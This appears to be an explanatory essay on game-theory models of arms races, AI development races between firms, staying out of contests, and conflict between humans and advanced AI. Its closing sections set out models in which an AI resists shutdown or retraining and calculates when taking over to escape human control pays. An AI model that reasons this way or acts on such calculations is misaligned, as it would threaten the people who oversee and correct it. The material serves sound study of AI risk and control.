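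Talk can prevent most such races, even though nobody can enforce a promise. In Baliga and Sjöström's simplified example, a government is one of three types. Very tough ones always arm, normal ones arm only if they are almost sure that the rival will, and fairly tough ones want to do whatever the rival does. Fairly tough governments gain most from knowing what the rival will do, so they send a hawkish message, which makes the rival more likely to arm but removes the doubt. The other two types send a conciliatory message. If very tough governments are rare enough, these messages reduce the chance of an arms race from 100% to almost zero.

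The weakness of this arrangement is that the most aggressive type says exactly the same things as the most peaceful one. Hitler, for example, signed a naval agreement with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to keep. Talk does not help if both sides are known to prefer attacking no matter what the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Unilateral steps and the rivals they suit

A gesture that involves a real loss is more convincing than talk, but it shows peaceful intent only if a greedy side would be unwilling to make it. With the payoffs in the earlier tables, being trusted is worth 2 to a peaceful side, which gets 3 from mutual peace instead of 1 from mutual attack. It is worth 4 to a greedy side, which gets 5 instead of 1 by attacking a rival that has let down its guard. A greedy side would therefore accept a larger loss to be trusted, so a gesture that takes the same amount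 from both sides cannot separate them. The greedy side must lose more than 4 and the peaceful side less than 2. Scrapping weapons that are useful only for attack might do this, since a side that never planned to attack loses little by it.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd concludes that costly signals can build trust if trustworthy players are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. He discusses the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

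The American psychologist Charles Osgood turned this idea into a procedure in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). One side announces a small conciliatory step, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise in return, and invites the rival to respond in kind. The rival must be able to check that the step happened. If it responds, larger steps follow. Throughout, the first side keeps enough arms to answer an attack, and it meets any attempt to exploit a step with a limited response.

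Small steps of restraint can reassure a rival and also give information about its motives. Suppose a weaker side thinks its rival is equally likely to be frightened or greedy. It expects a frightened rival to return a step 80% of the time and a greedy one 30% of the time. After one returned step, the chance that the rival is frightened rises to 73%, and after three it is 95%. But a patient greedy rival could return every small step while waiting for a large one. The weaker side would then learn nothing from the returned steps, and its growing confidence would be mistaken. Steps can also fail because the rival misreads them. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse a repeated security dilemma in which the sides gradually learn about each other, and in which conflict can spiral, become a trap or come in cycles.

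| Remedy | If the rival is frightened | If the rival is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Responding less to its arms | Slows the race | Lets it pull ahead |
| Talking | Can prevent a race if aggressive types are rare | It says whatever keeps the other side unarmed |
| Small steps that it can check | Build trust | It returns only what it can spare |
| Inspection | Removes one reason to arm | Gives warning but does not stop it |
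| Arming to deter | Confirms its fears | Can restrain it while it has something to lose |

Mistaking a greedy rival for a frightened one is dangerous, and so is the reverse. Jervis argues that British leaders, thinking of how the First World War had started, treated Hitler's grievances as limited, and that their policy would have suited a Germany that only wanted security. Treating a frightened rival as greedy starts the race that both sides wanted to avoid. Inspection is the least risky choice for a side that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces, but it only works if that side can understand what the inspectors find.

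A totally motivated opponent belongs in the last column, since gestures of goodwill can't change its mind.

### Races that could destroy the winner

Unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, the winner of an AI race might not benefit, because it could lose control of what it has built. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, model teams that each choose once how much safety to give up for speed, and find that the wish to finish first can lead teams to sacrifice safety. They also find that the danger can grow when teams know more about each other's capabilities, since a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to take risks.

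For states, the argument for racing assumes that the first to build superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at almost everything, would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that assumption and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. They also assume that states understand what is at stake and care mainly about their own survival. Three dangers follow:

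1. If the advantage would be decisive, a rival has reason to attack the project before it is finished, the same motive for preventive war that appears in bargaining models. A state can avoid this only if its rivals don't understand the stakes, don't know about the project, or think that they can win the race themselves.
2. A system that could overpower a rival's armed forces could overpower its builder's too. The advantage would be decisive only if capabilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, and fast growth is also when losing control is most likely.
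3. Whoever controls the system would have enormous power at home, which in a democracy could end the checks that the race was supposed to protect.

On this view, each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the others to, so the game is a stag hunt and inspection can solve it. That follows if states want only to be safe, but a greedy state that wanted to dominate the others might accept all three dangers. The case for inspection also depends on being able to tell superintelligence projects from civilian AI easily, which is doubtful when companies build their most capable systems as commercial products.

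### Two firms and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down. Each firm chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is level with or behind safety research. Once it moves ahead, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk may rise with the gap.

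Development costs nothing directly. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival does, with α larger than β. Slowing from full speed to the pace of safety research therefore costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival slows as well, the firm gets (1 − g)β of that back. These two costs set the boundaries between three regions of risk:

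lower boundary = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper boundary = (1 − g)α

Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%, safety research moves at half that speed, and firms discount future profits at 30% a year. (These rates come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with their unit of time set at ten years.) The boundaries are then 5% and 10% a year. The paper compares them with the "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the real, changing risk.

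Below 5%, racing pays better than pacing whatever the rival does, and the firms can't sustain pacing. Between 5% and 10%, both racing and pacing are equilibria. At 9%, each firm gets 4.0 years of current profit if both pace and only 3.4 if both race, but neither firm can secure the higher figure just by slowing down on its own. In the paper's example, if the rival raced throughout, a firm with a small lead would get 3.45 years of profit by racing at once and 3.40 by slowing until its rival caught up.

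Above 10%, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows, because the time without risk is worth more than the lead it gives up. Racing in every situation is then no longer an equilibrium.

In this model, only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. Slowing down doesn't reduce it if a firm is behind or level with a racing rival. A follower that slows down can even make things worse, because the leader then has a larger lead to protect and less reason to let the follower catch up. The weaker firm's equilibrium strategy is to keep racing until it draws level.

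Fiercer rivalry makes a mutual slowdown more attractive, but not slowing alone. If each firm's progress lowered its rival's profit by 18% a year instead of 10%, the lower boundary would fall from 5% to 1%, because two racing firms would mostly cancel out each other's gains. The upper boundary would stay at 10%. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries because it leaves firms less growth to give up. Greater patience can also favour pacing if the risk rises as the race goes on.

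Firms already far beyond the threshold may not pause at all, because existing systems remain dangerous during a pause and profits stop growing until safety research catches up. The table uses the same rates as before and assumes a constant risk whenever capability is ahead of safety. Its third column gives the longest wait that two firms that are level with each other would accept before returning to the threshold.

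| Yearly risk when ahead of safety | What the firms can sustain at the threshold | Longest pause they would accept to get back to it | Longest delay in detecting a cheat at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Racing only | None | None |
| 6% | Racing or pacing | 4 months | 11 months |
| 9% | Racing or pacing | 15 months | 6 years |
| 12% | Pacing | 22 months | Any |

The last column shows the harm done by hidden capabilities. In the middle region, firms can hold each other to pacing by threatening to race forever if either departs from it. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. But if a firm's new systems stay secret for a time L before release, a firm that cheats can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead. At a risk of 6%, pacing breaks down if cheating can stay hidden for a year.

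This seems to conflict with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's finding that information can increase the danger. The results differ because teams in their model choose a level of safety only once, so learning that a rival is close only affects how much risk they take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond later, so openness gives them a way to enforce restraint. Openness about internal progress is therefore more useful when firms can still change course than when they are about to finish.

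The AI is not a player in either model. It can't hide its abilities from its developers or resist a pause, and safety research advances at the same speed whether or not the firms slow down.

### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

AI companies changed their public positions on pausing during 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg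 and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

A firm that thinks the risk lies between the two boundaries should refuse to pause alone while asking everyone to pause together, even though this can look hypocritical. The condition about having a lead also makes some sense, because only a leader's pause reduces the risk. In the model, though, a firm with a large lead has more to lose by letting others catch up, so it may be least willing to pause when its pause would reduce the risk most.

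A company's public support for a slowdown is weak evidence that it will slow down. Every firm gains when its rivals hold back, so even one that intended to race would have reason to call for a slowdown. Letting outsiders watch internal development is stronger evidence, because it shortens the time a company can hide cheating. Fudenberg and Koh suggest "embedded evaluators", such as staff from the research organisation METR, who would track a company's systems before release. The news agency ANI reported in September that Anthropic had committed to admitting such evaluators and that Altman had promised OpenAI would do the same.

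The companies' ability to pace themselves also depends on how fast their profits rise with capability. If full-speed development raised a firm's profit by 100% a year and lowered its rival's by 50%, the boundaries would be 25% and 50% instead of 5% and 10%. Companies that cared only about profit would then race at a 20% yearly risk of disaster, which the public would be unlikely to accept. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to everyone else. Below the lower boundary, restraint would need an outside enforcer, but some critics of the proposals warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

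## Models of staying out of a contest

A player that refuses to compete gives up the prize and keeps whatever it has outside the contest. This differs from pausing in a technology race, because a firm that pauses usually plans to resume and still wants the prize. In models of refusal, a partially motivated player has aims it can pursue without power, so its outside option is worth something. A totally motivated player gets nothing from staying out, so it enters every contest it has some chance of winning without giving up too much.

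### When some effort beats none

In Tullock's basic lottery, a player gains from making a little effort instead of none whenever its rivals' total effort is below its own effective stake. In the worked example, humans have an effective stake of 1 and the adversary puts in 0.64 units of effort. The first small amount of human effort raises their chance of winning at a rate of 1/0.64, or 1.56, per unit, while each unit of effort subtracts 1 from their payoff. Competing leaves humans with 4% of their stake after subtracting their effort. If bystanders get nothing, as losers do, humans do better by competing than by staying out.

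If losers get nothing, a side with a 20% chance of winning does better by staying out when the winner leaves bystanders more than 4% of the prize. This threshold is the square of the chance of winning, so it is 25% for an equal and 1% for a side that wins one time in ten. A very weak side therefore needs only a small share to prefer staying out, but it also has the least power to make the winner leave it that share.

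The threshold also depends on how losers fare, what it costs to enter and how much damage a fight does:

| Change to the worked example | Share of the prize that bystanders must keep for refusal to be better |
|---|---|
| None | Over 4% |
| The loser keeps 10% of the prize | Over 13.2% |
| A fight destroys half of the prize | Over 2% |
| Entering costs humans 3% of the prize before they make any effort | Over 1% |
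| Entering costs humans 5% of the prize | Nothing |
| Humans who lose also forfeit other things worth as much as the prize | Nothing |

Destroying the prize lowers the threshold but does not remove it, since 2% is still more than nothing. Refusal becomes better outright if the fight also does enough damage to what humans hold outside the contest. If those holdings were worth ten times the prize, damage to more than 0.4% of them would be enough.

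*The Complexity of Tullock Contests* shows that as rivals' output grows, a contestant's effort shrinks smoothly to zero if decisiveness is 1 or less. If decisiveness is higher, effort can drop abruptly to zero, and the contestant stays out.

Entry costs can also keep out players who are as strong as everyone else. *Crowdsearch* (2023) models contests in which each agent privately knows its own cost of entry. If that cost is 5% of the prize for everyone, four equal contenders will enter Tullock's lottery, since each expects 1/16 of the prize, or 6.25%, after paying for its effort. With a fifth contender, each would expect only 1/25, or 4%, so the fifth stays out.

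Reichel (2025), in *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision*, models triathletes who decide after the swim whether to continue. Each continues only if swimming behind others saved enough energy to bring the disutility of effort in the rest of the race below a cutoff. This disutility rises with the square of effort, so it is low for small efforts. When two athletes' effective stakes are in a ratio of one to four, the weaker wins a third of the time and has an expected payoff, net of effort, of 22% of the prize. Withdrawing is therefore justified only if the alternative is worth more than 22% of the prize. An athlete's payoff from withdrawing depends on their own swim and the training they could do instead, and the remaining competitors can't reduce it.

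An adversary can usually reduce what a bystander keeps. In the worked example, the adversary keeps 64% of its stake if humans compete and almost all of it if they reliably stay out. It would gain by leaving them up to 36% of the prize, and they would gain by accepting anything above 4%. But once humans have given up the means to compete, the adversary can take that share back. This is the commitment problem from the bargaining models, so whether refusing to compete works depends on what stops the winner from taking what the bystanders have left.

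### The parable of the tribes

Schmookler, in *The Parable of the Tribes* (1984), argues that in the long run nothing stops it. He imagines several tribes living within reach of one another. If they all choose peace, they can all have it. If just one of them wants conquest, each of its neighbours faces one of four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | How the ways of power spread |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The conqueror kills the neighbour's people | Its own people settle the land |
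| Absorption | The conqueror rules them and changes their society | They now live and work within its system |
| Imitation | The neighbour defends itself by copying the conqueror's weapons and organisation | It becomes more like its enemy |
| Flight | The neighbour moves somewhere remote and poor | The conqueror takes the land it left |

His example of imitation is Japan, which industrialised after watching European powers divide up much of Asia.

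The process works by selection, so no one has to intend the result. Schmookler compares it to the darkening of British moths over many generations, after coal dust made pale ones easy for predators to spot. He argues that selection also changes what societies want. They first fought because they needed room to live, but the struggle came to favour those that wanted power beyond their material needs. On this account, total motivation spreads even if it was rare at the start.

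The losers' fate depends partly on how much more capable the winner is. A conqueror whose methods resemble those of the conquered can simply collect tribute. When the Spanish replaced the Incas as rulers of Peru, they kept many native rulers in lower positions, and much of village life went on as before. A conqueror with far more productive methods gains more by reorganising the society, and if it wants the land but has no use for the people, it has a motive to exterminate them. By this reasoning, humans would have more to fear from a much more capable AI than from one roughly at their own level, because the more capable AI could do much more with the land and energy they use.

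Schmookler assumes in the parable that nobody can stay out of reach forever. He accepts that some peoples survived in jungles, deserts and the Arctic, but thinks distance protects them only for a time, because transport improves and new methods make useless land worth taking. Large settled societies can't move away. But he also says that weaker ways of life can last for generations or even centuries alongside stronger ones. He doesn't say how fast they disappear, so a people deciding whether to arm can't use the parable to judge whether its refuge will last ten years or a thousand.

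The tribes also face the aggressor one at a time. Suppose instead that five tribes, each with a stake of 1 and a unit cost of 1, fight a single battle together against an aggressor with an effective stake of 4. If each decides alone how much to contribute, each relies on the others, and their combined effort is 0.16 units, the same as one tribe would make by itself. They win 20% of the time. If a binding agreement makes them act as one player with a stake of 5, they win 56% of the time, and each keeps 31% of its stake after costs instead of 17%. If victory gave the aggressor five territories instead of one, its stake would rise fivefold and the alliance's chance of winning would fall back to 20%.

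Schmookler could reply that a strong alliance is another form of imitation. He mentions the peoples along the Rhine and upper Danube, who formed larger federations during their long confrontation with Rome. But if every successful defence counts as imitation, the claim that power spreads in every case is partly true by definition. The defenders care about how much of their way of life they have to give up, and a defensive league may require them to give up much less than an empire would.

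The third assumption is that conquest strengthens the conqueror. If holding new territory uses more resources than the territory provides, each victory weakens the conqueror, and selection favours societies that do not expand.

Schmookler describes selection for power as an extremely important force in history but not the only one, which is a weaker claim than the parable might suggest. He accepts that a long rise in societies' power doesn't prove that selection for power caused it, because many of the same changes also served other goals. Antibiotics, silk and the idea of liberty could spread because people wanted them. His remedy is to reduce the anarchy between societies until they can choose to be "weak but secure and viable". That would require someone able to enforce the law against the strongest societies.

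### Games that players can leave

In game-theory models, the option to leave can protect cooperation among those who stay. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) studies a group version of the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, five players at a time are invited to join. Each contributor pays 1 into a pot, the pot triples, and everyone who joined gets an equal share whether or not they paid. "Loners" refuse to join and get a fixed income of 1. If all five join, each player nets 2 when everybody contributes and 0 when nobody does.

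The players copy whichever strategy is doing well, which produces a cycle:

1. When most players contribute, free riders do best, because a contributor in a group of five gets back only 3/5 of each unit it pays.
2. As free riders spread, the pot shrinks until the loners' income of 1 is better.
3. When most players are loners, the few who join often meet in pairs. A contributor in a pair gets back 3/2 of what it pays, so contributing is worthwhile again.

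If everyone had to join, they would all end up free riding and getting 0. With the option to refuse, cooperation keeps coming back, but the long-run average payoff is 1, the same as the loners' income, so the players do no better than if there had never been a public good. The whole benefit of being able to leave therefore comes from the outside income, which Hauert and colleagues assume doesn't depend on anyone else. If free riders could push that income below zero, joining a group of free riders would be better than staying out, and the cycle would stop.

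The cycle also needs more than two players in each game. *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation* reports that with only two, everyone ends up as a loner. That result suits a weaker side that only wants to be left alone, but it gives no reason to expect that refusing to play would lead a single stronger adversary to cooperate.

The option to leave a game is more useful when the game is repeated. *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games* (2022) finds almost full cooperation when players meet repeatedly and can stop and resume playing depending on what has happened, even in conditions where one-off optional games and repeated compulsory games produce little. Voluntary participation can also lower the cost of enforcement. In *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, penalties sustain cooperation in a group of n players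 at 1/n of what they would cost if everyone had to take part. But *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014) finds in simulations that cooperation collapses if anyone can join a group and survives if existing members can keep people out, so the option to leave may do little for cooperation unless members can also exclude others.

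The option to stay out can also help cooperators find one another. In *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) model people who can decline to play a prisoner's dilemma, and argue that everyone benefits on average if cooperators are more willing to play than defectors. Suppose two cooperators who play each other get 5 each, a cooperator who plays a defector loses 6, and declining is worth 0. If half of all people are cooperators and everyone has to play, a cooperator loses 0.5 per game on average. If cooperators accept 80% of games and defectors accept 40%, two thirds of a cooperator's partners are cooperators, and the cooperator gains 1.3 on average per game played.

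Some evidence suggests that defectors are less willing to play. Orbell, Schwartz-Shea and Simmons, in *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* (1984), expected cooperators to leave more often, because they have less to gain by staying. Their experiments didn't show this, and defectors may even have left more often. Their data suggest that cooperators often stay because they care about the group, even when they would gain more by leaving. The study defines exit as getting beyond the reach of whatever the group does, which a weaker party may be unable to do.

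Hauk and Nagel (2000), in *Choice of Partners in Multiple Two-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, tested what happens when a partner can override a refusal. They used the payoffs in the example above, with 7 for a defector who met a cooperator and −1 each for two defectors. Students in Barcelona played ten-round games with six partners at once, under three rules. Under the first, everyone had to play. Under the second, two partners played unless both refused. Under the third, they played only if both agreed.

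| Rule | Share of all choices that were cooperative | Share that were defections | Share with no game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must play | 36% | 64% | – |
| Either can insist on playing | 38% | 26% | 36% |
| Either can refuse | 25% | 20% | 54% |

Surprisingly, students cooperated more when their partner could override their exit than when the exit was guaranteed, and they defected far less than when they had no exit. Students whose partners overrode their refusal defected in 81% of those games, compared with 24% for students who had chosen to play. A student who forced an unwilling partner to play therefore usually lost 1 or 6, depending on their own move. The students were equals who could retaliate, so the result is weak evidence about a side that could do nothing once forced to play. It suggests that refusing can still work without a guaranteed exit if the side that overrides the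 refusal loses enough by doing so.

### Defence that makes conquest unprofitable

A side that refuses to compete for the prize can still fight for what it already holds. It can deter an attack without being able to win a war, as long as the adversary would lose more than it gained by attacking.

Tullock's lottery gives the condition. Let W be what the adversary would gain by taking the holding, c its unit cost, and D the effort that the defender has already put into protecting it. The first unit of attack raises the adversary's chance of success by 1/D, which is worth W/D. No attack pays if that is no more than c:

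D ≥ W/c

The defence has to be at least as large as the adversary's effective stake in the holding, which may be much smaller than its stake in the main prize. Suppose humans value their land at 1, the adversary values it at 0.1, and the adversary's unit cost is 1/2, as before. A defence of 0.2 units is enough, and humans keep 80% of the land's value after paying for the defence. Deterring the adversary from the main prize, which it values at 2, would take 4 units and cost humans four times what the prize is worth to them.

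The defender gains from full deterrence only if its effective stake in the holding is larger than the adversary's. Full deterrence is its best choice if its effective stake is at least twice as large. If its effective stake is larger but less than twice as large, the defender does better with a smaller defence that leaves some risk of attack.

Fortifications and difficult terrain reduce the effort needed. If each unit of defence is as effective as three units of attack, 0.07 units would protect the land. Defenders can also reduce W by leaving a conqueror little of use to capture, for example by refusing to work for it or by destroying what it came for. If they can convince the adversary that it would get only half as much, they need only half the defence.

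The defence has to exist before the attack and be hard to cut back. In peacetime a defender is tempted to save money, and if it does, attacking becomes worthwhile again. The required effort also grows with the adversary's capability. If the adversary's unit cost halved three times, protecting the land would take 1.6 units, more than the land is worth to humans. Defence, like distance, may only delay an attack by an adversary that keeps improving.

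A totally motivated adversary will respect this condition, since an attack that uses up more power than it gains would defeat its purpose. But it may value the holding more than the land alone would justify, because taking it also removes a possible future rival. Defences that could support an attack make this worse by raising W as well as D.

### Conditions for viable refusal

A weaker side can reasonably stay out if:

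- What it keeps is worth more than it would expect to gain by competing, and it can live on that without the winner's help.
- The winner can't reach what it keeps, or would lose more than it gained by taking it.
- This will stay true for as long as the weaker side needs, even as the winner grows stronger.
- The winner can tell that it is a bystander and not a rival preparing to compete later.
- If it can't protect itself, it has allies or an enforcer with both the strength and a reason to act.

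## Game models of humans facing advanced AI

The result of trading with a stronger AI, fighting it or staying out of its way depends on the AI's goals. The usual argument that it would seek power applies even if nobody designed it to. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems with almost any goal would tend to acquire resources and protect themselves, because both help to achieve the goal.

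Turner, Smith and colleagues gave this idea a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Suppose, for example, that an AI can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or avoid it, which keeps three other outcomes open. If its goal ranks the four outcomes at random, its favourite will be among those three 75% of the time. With 99 other outcomes, the figure is 99%. Most randomly drawn goals therefore favour avoiding shutdown. But training does not draw goals at random, and the AI in this example gives up nothing by avoiding shutdown, so the example provides little evidence of how much an AI would sacrifice to avoid it.

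Competition could also favour AI systems that seek power. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that companies and armies will hand more and more decisions to whichever systems compete best, and that selfish systems will tend to spread. This is Schmookler's parable with AI systems in place of tribes, except that humans do the selecting at first, so they can still reject systems that grab power.

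The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a more limited claim about systems that have advanced capabilities, make and carry out plans, and understand their own situation well enough to see what power would do for them. He has also suggested that systems with short-term aims are less likely to seek power. An AI that cared only about the next hour would have no use for power that took a month to gather.

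Even an AI that meets all these conditions may have only a limited interest in power. If it wants power just as a means, power is worth only what it adds to the AI's real goal. Suppose a successful takeover would achieve the whole goal, a failed one would achieve none of it, and lawful means would achieve 90%. The AI should then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If lawful means would achieve only 10%, any chance above 10% is enough. The most worrying AI systems are therefore those that can always use more resources and would get little of what they want without seizing them.

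### Why humans and AI might attack each other

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, ask what the law could do about AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. Under present law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will. It often has reason to, since a system whose goals overlap with the company's by 40% is worth less to it than a replacement with 80% overlap. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and governments would then take the company's side. Replacing the system benefits the company but exposes everyone else to the AI's resistance.

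Salib and Goldstein model humans and advanced AI as the players in a two-player game. A human "attack" can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack means anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each pair of payoffs lists the human payoff first.

| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
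| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

A one-sided attack destroys a sixth of the total value of 6,000 and gives the attacker the rest. A mutual attack destroys two thirds. These payoffs make the game a prisoner's dilemma, a result that depends only on their order. Threatening the AI with punishment does not help, because it already expects humans to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

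One remedy would be to protect AI systems from deletion and forced retraining while letting their owners put them to work. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans get 3,500 from exploiting an obedient AI and the AI gets 1,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so neither has a reason to change. But if humans stopped exploiting the AI, it would have a reason to attack, because it could get 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by obeying.

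The arrangement is also fragile. It works only if the AI gets more than 1,000 and humans get more than 3,000, which is possible with 5,000 units to share. If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no division satisfies both conditions. An AI share of 1,001 leaves humans with 2,998, so they would rather stop exploiting the AI, which would then attack. War still isn't certain. If the AI got 1,500 of the 3,999, both sides would choose at random in equilibrium, and the AI would attack about a third of the time.

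Humans would also find it hard to make a credible promise of protection from shutdown. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from this protection, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it later, especially if they fear the AI is growing stronger.

### Replacing one large game with many small trades

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed. A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit and no court to enforce the contract. But ordinary courts can enforce a contract in which humans provide some computing power and an AI designs a vaccine.

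Each trade is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep the bargain and 1 if neither does, while a side that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with 0. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and legal costs, cheating brings only 2, so both sides keep the bargain. The other rights make contracts worth having. Without property rights, anyone could take what the AI earned. Without the right to sue for damage, humans could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted their terms.

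The two sides can trade repeatedly, but an attack ends the game. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both would then do best by keeping the peace. Trade has an advantage over protection from shutdown because it makes both sides richer, so neither has to rely on the other's generosity.

Some evidence from human conflicts supports this. Salib and Goldstein cite a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. They also cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Neither result involves a party that could do without its trading partners.

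### How much trade peace requires

The figure of 1,667 rounds treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of rounds needed, but that is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ per round, endless trade is worth

3/(1 − δ)

Endless trade is worth more than the 5,000 from a successful attack only if the discount factor δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.99, trade is worth 300 even if it continues forever, so a successful attack yields more than peace over any number of rounds.

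How demanding this is depends on the length of a round. A discount factor of 0.9994 means valuing next year's gains at about 80% of today's if the sides trade once a day, which is not unusually patient, but at over 99% if they trade once a month. Any risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience. A perfectly patient AI that faced a 0.1% chance of replacement each round would value endless trade at 3,000, and would gain more by attacking a peaceful partner.

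Past trade provides less protection than the model suggests. Salib and Goldstein set an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if its earlier earnings disappeared. If it keeps them, 1,667 rounds of past trade do nothing to deter an attack, and peace requires at least that many rounds still to come. Peace also requires that the game have no known last round, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Each side would attack in that round, so each would have reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the start.

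Even with enough future trade, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. A side that trades while the other attacks gets 0, and it would get 1,000 by attacking too. If T is the value of the whole series of trades, a side should choose trade when it thinks the chance that the other will also trade is above

1,000/(T − 4,000)

| Rounds of trade expected | Value to each side | Confidence needed that the other side will trade |
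|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

The proposed rights therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, the game that some other models of humans and AI start with. Salib and Goldstein accept that the original game might already be a stag hunt, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. With their numbers, the original game would be a stag hunt if a one-sided attack destroyed more than half of the total value. Peace would then be possible without new rights, though each side would still need to trust the other not to attack.

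A shared signal could provide some of that confidence. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* borrows the game theorist Robert Aumann's idea of a correlated equilibrium, in which a neutral source recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it if the others comply. Traffic lights do this for drivers. The paper suggests that publicly negotiated constitutional rules, or scientific models of risk, could do it for humans and AI. Such a signal could help the two sides settle on trade in Salib and Goldstein's final game, but not on peace in their first, because that game is a prisoner's dilemma.

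All of this assumes that the AI cares about how much it has rather than how much more it has than humans. An AI that wanted computing power to pursue some other goal would benefit from a trade worth 3 to each side. An AI that wanted only power over humans would have no reason to keep trading, because the same trade would leave the balance unchanged and only an attack would improve its position.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, meaning roughly human ability with a wide margin on either side. Humans can switch off a weaker system. A system that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking.

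### Shutdown and the patient AI

Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) calculates how much an AI would sacrifice to escape human control. The AI earns 1 unit of reward at each step while it is running. Humans shut it down for good with probability p per step, unless it first takes over at a one-time cost of C. With a discount factor of γ:

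value of complying = 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

value of taking over = γ/(1 − γ) − C

If the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, complying is worth about 50 to the AI and taking over is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward it loses by confronting humans. The AI therefore gains from confrontation if C is less than about 49 steps of reward. It need not dislike humans or value power for its own sake, since all it gains is freedom from shutdown.

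Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can instead fail, and failure means immediate shutdown, an attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success exceeds the threshold in the last column of the table, even if the attempt has no other downside.

| Risk of shutdown per step | Highest cost at which a certain takeover pays, in steps of reward | Chance of success needed if an attempt costs nothing |
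|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9% |
| 1% | 49 | 51% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 92% |
| 0.01% | None | Even certain success is not enough |

An AI with an even chance of winning should comply when the risk of shutdown is 1%. When the risk is 0.01%, it should comply even if it is certain to win, because a takeover uses up a step that would have earned it a reward.

Humans who distrust an AI can give it a reason to attempt the takeover they fear. Suppose a takeover is certain to succeed but would require the AI to forgo 20 steps of reward. An AI that faces a 0.1% risk of shutdown will comply, but if humans grow suspicious and raise the risk to 1%, it will fight. Expecting either cooperation or conflict can therefore be self-fulfilling, as in a stag hunt. Saklakov mentions this feedback but leaves it out of the formal model, which treats the AI's incentive as fixed.

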